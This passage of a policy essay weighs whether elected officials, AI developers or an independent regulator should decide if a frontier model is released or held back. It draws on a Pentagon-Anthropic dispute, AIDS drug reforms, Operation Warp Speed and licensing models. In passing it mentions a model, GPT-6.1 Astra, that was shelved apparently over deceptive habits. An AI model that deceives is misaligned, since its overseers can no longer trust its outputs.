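A developer's best objection is probably that Congress never clearly authorized the order. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear statutory language before accepting that Congress gave the executive a power of vast importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

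The government's best reply is that the DPA gives presidents the authority Truman lacked, because it expressly lets them direct private companies for national defense. This argument is persuasive for a priority order but less so for forced retraining. It is also weak if officials want to take the model's files outright, because Congress let the DPA's original power to requisition property expire in 1953.

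An order to remove Claude's limits on surveillance and weapons would also raise a First Amendment problem. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, the order would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some of the ways social media companies select and arrange posts as protected expression. But several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and it is unsettled whether it covers training AI models.

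The government could reply that it wants a working tool and is not asking Anthropic to say anything. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which held that Congress could require universities to give military recruiters equal access because the rule governed universities' conduct, not their speech. I think this is a good answer to an objection about contract terms, since nobody would take the Pentagon's private use of Claude as a statement by Anthropic. It is less convincing for retraining, where Anthropic's own staff would have to rewrite the principles that guide the model's answers.

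The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A model's files are valuable trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a developer could object that a forced release is a taking. The government would answer that it pays for what it orders, and that a developer running a hosted model for the Pentagon still owns the model. More fundamentally, the clause requires payment but does not forbid the taking, and the Court said in *Monsanto* that an owner generally cannot get an injunction against an authorized taking if it can sue for compensation afterward. An order to publish a model's weights could cost taxpayers billions of dollars, but the takings objection alone would probably not keep the weights private.

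A developer might well win in court. Dodge told the Associated Press that he did not expect the government to prevail if it invoked the act against Anthropic. But Baker observes that possible authority sometimes gives officials enough leverage to get a result without using the law, and a company facing criminal penalties and a long lawsuit may prefer to compromise.

### Powers that stop a release or punish a refusal

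Other federal powers are less useful for an override. Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid a company to send technology abroad or give foreign nationals access to it without a license. In June 2026 an order of this kind led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Export controls can't be used to force a release, however, because a license permits an export without requiring it. The White House had also set up a 30-day pre-release review of very capable models that month, but Forrest describes the process as voluntary. Officials therefore have a firmer legal basis for blocking a model than for forcing its release.

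The government can use its purchasing power to reward or punish a developer, but that power does not give it the authority to release a model.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directs defense and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

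The memorandum does not mention usage restrictions or the phrase "all lawful uses", so it is arguable whether it covers a ban like Anthropic's. A contract term makes some uses a breach but does not physically prevent them. The policy plainly covers a remote shutoff. It might also cover a model trained to refuse certain orders, especially since the memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable" and to comply with laws and government policies, with no mention of vendors' policies.

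As a penalty, agencies must end contracts, including subcontracting work, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's senior advisers. The memorandum also calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and directs agencies to close the gap between what they have and what the public can use. But it does not invoke the DPA or create any new power to compel a sale, so a developer willing to lose the contracts can still refuse.

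The European Union's AI Act likewise lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model but not order its release. The Commission can require the developer to hand over documents and provide access to the model for an evaluation. If the developer has broken the act's rules or the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. Developers that do not comply face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European government that wanted to force a developer to supply its army would have to use another law.

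## The case for giving elected officials the final say

Many people think elected officials should win these disputes, whatever the Defense Production Act turns out to allow. Their simplest argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Fortune (2025) reports that when a television interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He had just said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions.

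Before the ultimatum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, made the constitutional argument that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and everyone else complies. A company that adds its own limits is making policy, and "that is not democratic", he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. Michael and Hegseth are also unelected, but both answer to an elected president.

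Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*. Judge Lin found no evidence of this, and Anthropic said that to its knowledge the two bans had not affected any government mission. Hegseth's supporters can fairly answer that they are worried about the next war, and that a state can't let a supplier decide how it defends itself. The D.C. Circuit majority was sympathetic to that worry.

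Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argues that even a modest restriction in a supplier's contract gives the supplier a say in how it is interpreted. If the contract says "you cannot target innocent civilians", for example, somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, considers this the strongest form of the democratic argument but rejects it. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Luckey warned of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". He sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an obvious stake in being seen as a more obliging supplier.

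Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor with no such stake, agrees with part of this argument. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but still thinks the company had no business setting them. Its leaders are unelected, Gantt argues, and a new chief executive or board could quietly drop the limits, leaving the public with no recourse.

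Neither Rozenshtein nor Gantt endorses forcing a company to supply what it has refused. Rozenshtein says Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another vendor, and Gantt calls the supply chain risk designation an abuse of power. Both support public control over how the government uses AI, which is much narrower than a power to override any safety hold.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, comes closer to that stronger view. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes with approval, Thompson argues that if Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons holds, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. In that case, he says, the company must leave the final decisions about use "to Congress and the President" or expect the government to destroy it. Wiblin objects that Thompson slides from predicting what a powerful state will do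 to excusing it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer Gruber's simpler question of whether elected leaders or defense contractors should set defense policy.

### What officials know and what companies want

Officials also have information that a developer lacks. A commander may know of a threat that he cannot describe to a supplier, and Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), autonomous detection and strike systems in Ukraine have engaged targets at three to four times the usual rate, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. A developer that considers only what its model might do wrong will overlook the harm of going without it.

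But the developer has information too, mainly about how the model fails, and an urgent need for a weapon does not make it reliable. Those who favor official control would treat this knowledge as advice. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review target lists. Ford could presumably have told the Army how much weight a B-24 could carry, but the Army could have overloaded one anyway. On this view, Amodei was entitled to warn the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still choose to take the risk.

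The remaining argument is about developers' motives. Hegseth said that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*, and President Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Suspicion of Amodei also comes from the left. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* argues that he wants to write his own rules, as every chief executive does.

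Anthropic gave up a great deal of business to keep its two limits, so they are hard to attribute to greed. The charge that they were political is harder to dismiss, because the company said they reflected its values, and sincere beliefs can still be political. Gantt adds that commercial pressure could also push a company to drop its limits. Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and shareholders may not want to keep losing money over a principle. That possibility gives voters a reason not to rely on a company's safety hold, but it does not justify officials in overriding one.

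### How outside pressure changed the rules for AIDS drugs

The best medical evidence for this view comes from the AIDS epidemic, when activists and politicians pushed the FDA to be less cautious. In the 1980s a new drug usually took three to seven years to get through testing and approval, and the activists' friends were dying much sooner than that. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that this rigid approach had worked well for other diseases but suited HIV badly, and that the activists knew it.

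The FDA could move fast when the evidence was overwhelming. In the first successful trial of AZT, 19 patients on a placebo and one on the drug had died after 24 weeks, according to *When to start antiretroviral therapy*. The agency approved AZT in March 1987 after a three-and-a-half-month review. Activists wanted similar speed for other drugs and wanted patients to have access to promising ones while trials continued.

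In October 1988 at least a thousand protesters tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 150 of them. Eight days later the agency announced faster approval procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. The protest was only one cause. A deregulation task force chaired by Vice President George Bush had also asked for the change, and Bush had met the FDA commissioner, Frank Young, about it in July.

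The main changes, as FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* describes them, came in four steps.

| Date | Change | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | Treatment protocols for investigational drugs | Seriously ill patients could get promising drugs before approval |
| October 1988 | Expedited development | Well-designed mid-stage trials could sometimes support approval without a large final trial |
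| April 1992 | Parallel track | AIDS patients who could not join a trial and had no satisfactory treatment could get drugs still under study |
| December 1992 | Accelerated approval | The FDA could approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a laboratory result that reasonably predicts benefit, if the company confirmed the benefit later |

Patients got drugs sooner, but the drugs varied a lot in quality. More than 21,000 people took the drug ddI through expanded access between 1989 and 1991. The FDA approved it in October 1991 because a trial showed that it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Mark Harrington, one of the activists who had campaigned for the faster rules, writes in *Access Versus Answers* (1996) that a year later the same trial confirmed a modest benefit.

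The next drug, ddC, could cause crippling nerve pain, and the only solid trial had found twice as many deaths in the first year among patients on ddC alone as among those on AZT. The FDA approved it in 1992 for use with AZT, and its maker, Roche, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a government-funded trial found that, for patients who had already taken AZT, the combination was no better than AZT alone. Harrington sat on the advisory panel and voted for ddC. In *TAG at 20 Part II*, he says he did so because patients desperately needed new treatments, not because the drug looked effective.

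By 1994 Harrington's organization, the Treatment Action Group, was asking the FDA to slow down. It objected when Roche sought accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, after testing it on fewer than a thousand people for less than a year. Other activists were furious. But Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials to 3,000 patients, and Abbott ran a trial that the activists had helped design. The Abbott trial showed in 1996 that the company's drug ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

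Matthews and Iltis (2015), in *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, conclude that the reforms improved outcomes and reduced harm overall, even though many later trials were less rigorous. They contrast this with breast cancer in the 1990s, when patients sued insurers that refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants. Many patients won, and few wanted to join a trial in which they might not get the treatment. When researchers finally finished the trials, they found that the treatment did not prolong survival and shortened some patients' lives.

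Both campaigns had sympathetic patients and a plausible complaint about delay. In the AIDS case, outsiders changed the rules, but the FDA's scientists still judged each drug. In the breast cancer case, judges and juries ruled on individual claims before the evidence was in. The AIDS reforms are therefore good evidence that elected officials should be able to tell experts they are giving too little weight to the harm done by delay, but weaker evidence for letting officials decide about a particular product. People with AIDS were also asking to take a risk themselves, whereas an official who releases an AI model puts other people at risk.

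### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments to develop Covid-19 vaccines. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, the partnership delivered several safe and effective vaccines about ten months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, compared with the usual ten to fifteen years. If political leaders had stayed out of vaccine development, people would have waited much longer.

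The leaders mostly sped up funding and manufacturing. Normally a company waits for good trial results before it pays for the next trial or builds a factory. The government backed several vaccine technologies at once, helped companies start large-scale production while trials were still running, and promised to buy the doses. It agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, and its purchase orders came to $29.2 billion in all, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have paid for useless doses, but nobody would have had to take them.

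The science changed much less. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, found that vaccine development followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases. According to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, the FDA reviewed trial endpoints and statistical power under its standard processes. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that companies also submitted more efficacy data than is typical for vaccines. The White House pressed the FDA over the timing of authorization, but the program's success did not depend on overruling the reviewers.

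A government impatient with a safety hold could copy much of Warp Speed's approach. It could lend the developer computing capacity, pay for outside testers, or fund work on the fault that caused the hold. This would help most when the developer is short of people or computers. It would help less if nobody knows how to fix the model. Officials would then have to choose between waiting and releasing a model that had not met the standard, a choice Warp Speed mostly avoided.

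### Elections, secrecy and the public

Critics reply that presidents think about the next election. The FDA announced its 1988 procedures less than three weeks before an election in which Bush was the Republican candidate, and the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force called the announcement "a media event" staged for his campaign. Young denied it and said he had worked on the plan for four years. The timing does not make the policy wrong, and AI companies also think short-term. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that developers have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast".

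Still, that reply shows only that both sides are impatient. A president can take credit for a release before an election, while the harm may appear long afterward. A president in a second term also cannot run again.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for the democratic argument, because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* describes how legislators struggle to learn the facts about hidden cyber operations and can react only afterward. A release override under a classified contract would create much the same problem. Gantt points out that a company's limits can be just as obscure. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI. But they learned about it because Anthropic was able to refuse in public. If officials could override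 a refusal in secret, there might be no public dispute to learn from.

Officials were also probably not speaking for the public. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Elected officials also disagreed with each other. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, called the two limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Coons, 2026). Hegseth's supporters can answer that authority comes from elections, not polls. But Coons was elected too, so this doesn't explain why the executive branch should decide alone.

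Authority over military use does not imply authority over general release. Generals answer for what soldiers do with a weapon, but no chain of command covers the millions of people who would use a new version of ChatGPT. There is a reasonable separate argument for official control over general release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model broadly because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers so that they could protect themselves first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* approves of the choice but objects that the public had to depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic was also choosing who would get protection first, which looks like a public decision.

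The article's remedy, however, is to let regulators pause a release when a model crosses a line defined in advance. If officials wrongly block a model, they can usually allow it later, but they cannot take back open weights that they wrongly forced a developer to publish. The public's stake in a dangerous model therefore supports official power to stop a release much more clearly than power to compel one.

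### Setting rules and deciding single cases

Congress has passed little law on military AI, though Michael's argument assumes that it has already set the policy. Rozenshtein says Congress has required some reporting and set up some governance structures, but has set no substantive rules on which uses the military may pursue. Michael replied that surveillance laws had already gone through the democratic process and that the department had its own regulations on autonomy. But many of those laws are older than the AI tools in dispute, so Congress's silence is weak evidence that it approves.

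Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military can buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Such rules would survive a change of president or supplier. Legislators would write them before knowing which company would be affected, and would have to defend them in public. Critics call this unrealistic with the present Congress. Gantt answers that limits set by private companies delay legislation further by reducing the pressure to pass it, and notes that Congress passed its main law on intelligence surveillance in 1978 only after investigators had exposed domestic spying.

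General rules cannot foresee every emergency, and someone will sometimes have to decide a single case quickly. Congress can prepare for that too, as it did for medicines with emergency use authorizations. An AI law could allow a release override only if the official met a test that Congress had written before the dispute began. Hegseth had no such test to meet. His "any lawful use" policy of January 2026 was a general rule covering every AI vendor, but his department wrote it for its own benefit and Congress never voted on it.

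## The case for letting the developer's refusal stand

Most of Anthropic's supporters in court defended a company's right to refuse to supply a product it considers dangerous, not a right to set military policy. They accepted that the government may then buy from someone else. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) concedes the same point, calling it the department's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision". Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes a brief in which former senior national security officials wrote that Anthropic may "configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses" and that the department may refuse to buy them.

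Another 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former service secretaries, also backed Anthropic, according to Newsday (2026). More than 30 employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did too, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Civil liberties groups went a little further in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined. It called even a decision to stop buying from Anthropic "highly suspect" because the motive looked retaliatory.

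Some people who opposed the punishment also disliked what Anthropic had done. Dean Ball worked in the Trump administration when it expanded Anthropic's contract. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he writes that a manufacturer may reasonably say its fighter jet isn't certified above a certain altitude, but that telling the military it may not fly that high is making policy. He thinks private firms probably shouldn't try to set such terms, but that punishing a refusal attacks private property, since the Pentagon could use the same threat to make Google hand over everyone's searches. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) supported the company because the record did not show that the Pentagon had followed the required procedures, but urged the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers.

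Ball's argument works even if Anthropic is wrong about the danger. Other arguments for respecting a refusal depend on what the developer knows, what it would be responsible for, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What the developer knows

The argument from knowledge runs like this:

1. The developer trained and tested the model, so it knows better than anyone else how the model fails.
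2. Whether a release or a use is safe enough depends mainly on how the model fails.
3. Whoever knows most about the main question should answer it.
4. Therefore the developer's refusal should stand.

Anthropic made this argument about autonomous weapons. FIRE quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describing the company's position as "expert technical judgment". The argument fits GPT-6.1 Astra even better, because an official who wanted the model released would have had little evidence to counter OpenAI's own test results.

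The weakest premise is that safety depends mainly on how the model fails. Safety also depends on what would happen without the model, and officials may know more about that than the developer does. An error rate that would be unacceptable on a routine patrol might be tolerable in an emergency like Michael's drone swarm. Alex Irpan, who signed the rival employees' brief, opposes autonomous weapons but allows for this kind of exception. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) gives the example of a missile already in the air, when people may have no time to react.

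The argument also does little for Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, because the main fear there is that Claude would do the job well, and the reasons for that fear don't depend on having tested the model. Irpan argues that Americans are now protected largely by the effort it takes to pull together everything the government holds on one person, and that AI could remove most of that effort. According to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the brief attached to it, agencies already buy Americans' data from commercial brokers, and no statute stops them from buying records they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get.

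### Responsibility for the harm

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The premises are that anyone who knowingly supplies a dangerous tool shares the blame for the harm it does, and that the state should not force people to take on that blame. A developer may therefore refuse even if officials have good reasons for wanting the model. Unlike the argument from knowledge, this one holds even if the developer is wrong, as long as it is sincere.

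Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars, told the D.C. Circuit that limits like Anthropic's reflect "caution, not defiance". They said they did not favor the company in general, and many disagree with its aims for AI. They supported it because they believe people must remain responsible for decisions about human life, and that autonomous weapons shift this responsibility to machines.

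According to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), four human rights groups argued in a brief supporting neither side that the military's use of Claude in the Iran war exposed Anthropic and its officers to possible prosecution for war crimes. Defenders of official control can reply that when an elected government orders a company to supply a model and then decides how to use it, the responsibility belongs to the government. But if a supplier can be prosecuted for what its customer does, it is hard to see how the customer could be entitled to force the sale.

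But these groups also criticized Anthropic's restrictions as "meager" because they still let Claude recommend targets so quickly that human approval becomes a formality, and because they protect only Americans from mass surveillance. A company that refuses on grounds of responsibility has to explain why that responsibility covers only the two uses it chose.

A company's employees and shareholders may disagree, so it is also unclear whose conscience is at stake. The argument from conscience is strongest when officials need particular engineers to do something those engineers think is wrong, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards. It is weaker when the military already has the model and only wants to be released from a promise in the contract.

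### Whether waiting is the safer mistake

The argument from asymmetry compares two ways of being wrong:

1. If a safety hold turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can lift it later at little cost.
2. If a release turns out to be a mistake, some of the harm may be permanent.
3. Under serious doubt, it is better to risk the mistake that is easier to repair.
4. Therefore the hold should stand while serious doubt remains.

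The weak point in this argument is the phrase "at little cost", because people can die during a delay, as AIDS activists knew. Wrongly holding a model back and wrongly releasing it can both do permanent harm, so the answer depends on how likely and how severe each harm would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a developer wants three months to repair a suspected fault, and the delay would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits, including benefits to national security. If the fault is real and the model is released without the repair, the damage will be $50 billion with open weights, but only $10 billion if the model is hosted, because the developer can withdraw it at the first signs of trouble. Assume for now that three months is enough to repair the fault completely.

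Waiting costs $1 billion whether or not the fault is real. The expected loss from releasing is the probability that the fault is real times the damage it would do.

| Probability that the fault is real | Loss from waiting | Expected loss from releasing open weights | Expected loss from releasing a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
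| 5% | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

Holding a model back is the better choice when the chance of a real fault exceeds the loss from delay divided by the damage the fault would cause. That threshold is 2 percent for open weights and 10 percent for the hosted model. At a 5 percent chance of a fault, the developer should therefore hold back the open weights but release the hosted model. When nobody can undo a release, a much smaller chance of harm can justify a hold, though this doesn't prove that waiting is always right.

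The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the country is at war and the delay costs $10 billion, the break-even point rises to 20 percent for open weights. For the hosted model it rises to 100 percent, so waiting would never be the cheaper choice. If the repair has only a 50 percent chance of working and the developer releases the model after three months regardless, waiting avoids only half the expected damage, and the original break-even points double to 4 and 20 percent. Military uses can also bring a hosted model's break-even point closer to that of open weights, because cutting off access can't undo deaths from a mistaken strike.

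The example also shows the limits of the argument that the developer should decide because it knows the most. The developer is probably the best judge of whether the fault is real, but officials may know more about the harm delay would cause, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage the fault could do. A developer that claims the final say on that basis is claiming to be the best judge of all three.

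Long holds are harder to defend than short ones. If every three months of delay costs $1 billion, a two-year hold costs $8 billion, and the break-even point for open weights rises to 16 percent. A developer that relies on the asymmetry argument should therefore say what would end its hold.

Amodei partly did this for weapons. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. He did not specify in his statement how reliable they would need to be. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists point to a contrasting case, the self-driving car company Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. The theologians themselves would reject even perfectly reliable autonomous weapons. The asymmetry argument doesn't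 support the permanent ban they want, because it only defends waiting.

### If a rival will supply the same thing

A hold may achieve little if another company supplies what the developer withholds. Rozenshtein notes that by late February 2026, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

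Some employees of those companies tried to stop this. More than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter by the evening of February 26, asking their employers to adopt the same limits as Anthropic. According to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*, the number later reached nearly 900, which is less than half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce. OpenAI went ahead with its Pentagon deal anyway.

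This objection weakens the asymmetry argument less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a rival will immediately supply a model that is just as useful and just as faulty. The developer's hold then prevents only a quarter of the expected damage, but society also loses only a quarter of the expected benefits. The break-even point stays the same, and the decision matters less either way. The hold does harm if the rival's model is more dangerous than the one on hold. It does more good than the example suggests if the fault is specific to one model, as GPT-6.1 Astra's habits may have been, because customers who switch then get a safer one.

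Someone who refuses on grounds of responsibility can ignore the objection that others will do it anyway. A doctor who refuses to take part in an execution, for example, has the same reason to refuse even if another doctor is willing.

### Whether a few firms would hold too much power

The most serious objection is that respecting every refusal would let a handful of companies make decisions that belong to the public. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson bases his warning to Anthropic on the premise that a state's power comes from its "ability to project force and coerce others". Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* treats the dispute as a struggle over who has ultimate power in society. O'Neill, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026), says that companies should not "dictate the terms of war".

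The usual reply is that a developer that refuses to sell is not giving the government orders. As a group of former judges wrote in a brief quoted by KVIA, "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". The Pentagon could buy another model or build its own, whereas an override would force the company to act.

That reply depends on the government having other suppliers. Until shortly before the dispute, according to Hyperdimensional, Claude was the only language model available for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal mattered more than an ordinary supplier's would. If every frontier developer had agreed to the open letter, the military would have had no American supplier for those uses, and the limits would have worked like a law that no legislature had passed. The objection about rivals therefore weakens the objection about private power, because one company's refusal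 gives it little power over the government if competitors will readily supply an equivalent model. If they won't, the refusal protects people more effectively, but leaving the decision to a private company is much harder to justify.

Ball answers that the government can reduce its dependence on a supplier without punishing it. The Pentagon could have canceled the contract and written a procurement rule barring contractors from accepting policy limits like Anthropic's in classified work. He also warns against assuming that "democratic" control means government control, since officials may use a technology against the people they answer to. This is a strong reply when officials want surveillance tools, because the public may need protection from those officials.

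The case for letting the developer's refusal stand is less convincing when the hold is on a general release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public had no say in the decision and little way to check the reasons for it. The objection that a private company should not hold such power is therefore a good reason to have somebody outside the company examine its evidence, but the official pressing for the release is a poor choice for that job.

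## The case for an independent regulator or a two-key rule

An expert agency could examine the company's evidence instead. Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a frontier model until the agency had judged it safe enough, much as a drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. No US law requires this for AI, although *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both supported the idea in 2023.

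The United States introduced drug licensing after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after testing its flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador suggests that AI may now be where medicine was shortly before that disaster.

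### Licensing by an expert agency

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible licenses. A deployment license would let a company release a model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards. A development license would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and the company's staff may already be using it. A milder option is an authority that fines companies for breaking the standards, but a fine comes after release, which is too late for open weights.

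Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the riskiest models, and only if other approaches look inadequate. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which might benefit if smaller rivals struggled to get a license. They acknowledge that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

Salvador works out a procedure in more detail. It borrows from type certification, the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design:

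1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train the model. It describes the model and the abilities it expects, and shows that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks whether the results of those experiments meet the requirements.
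4. If they do, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the precautions the developer must keep up afterward.

Setting the requirements before the results come in would help with a hold like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company and its critics could both refer to a defined limit on deception. But an update to an existing model might not go through the process if its new training used less computing than the threshold.

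The FAA's record is the best evidence for this approach. When Salvador wrote, US commercial aviation had recorded only two deaths since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified that plane after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Aircraft engineers also have decades of experience with what makes planes crash, while for AI, according to Salvador, two of the main unsolved problems are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably test them.

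Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature rules could lock in bad standards. They also worry about staffing. An agency that understands the technology less well than the companies it regulates may end up serving those companies, a problem called regulatory capture. They suggest making former regulators wait before working for companies they regulated, and rotating staff between posts. Neither measure would produce more experts, and frontier developers can pay them far more than a government can.

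A license also permits a release without requiring one. If OpenAI shelves a model and never applies for a license, the regulator has nothing to decide and the hold stands. If a company gave in to pressure from officials to release a model, it still could not lawfully do so until the regulator agreed.

### How a two-key rule works

A two-key rule requires the consent of two separate bodies. The name comes from missile launch systems in which two officers must each turn a key. If the developer and a regulator held the keys, neither the company nor officials could release a model alone. New drugs already reach the market in roughly this way, since a company has to apply and the FDA has to approve. For AI, Congress would also have to bar officials from using another law, such as the Defense Production Act, in place of the developer's consent.

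In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations that accept a project only if two evaluators approve it with organizations that accept it if either one does. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

Suppose that two bodies each wrongly approve a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and wrongly block a safe one with probability 0.1, and that their mistakes are independent. A two-key rule, which requires both to approve, would release a dangerous model with probability 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) and block a safe one with probability 0.19 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either body could release a model alone, the probability of releasing a dangerous model would be 0.36 (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and the probability of blocking a safe one would be 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1).

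Political pressure can make the two bodies' mistakes coincide. Suppose pressure makes both bodies approve a dangerous model in a tenth of cases, and in the rest they err independently as before. The rate of wrong approvals under the two-key rule then more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.136.

| Who has to approve | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked | Dangerous model released, with shared pressure |
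|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Both bodies | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.136 |
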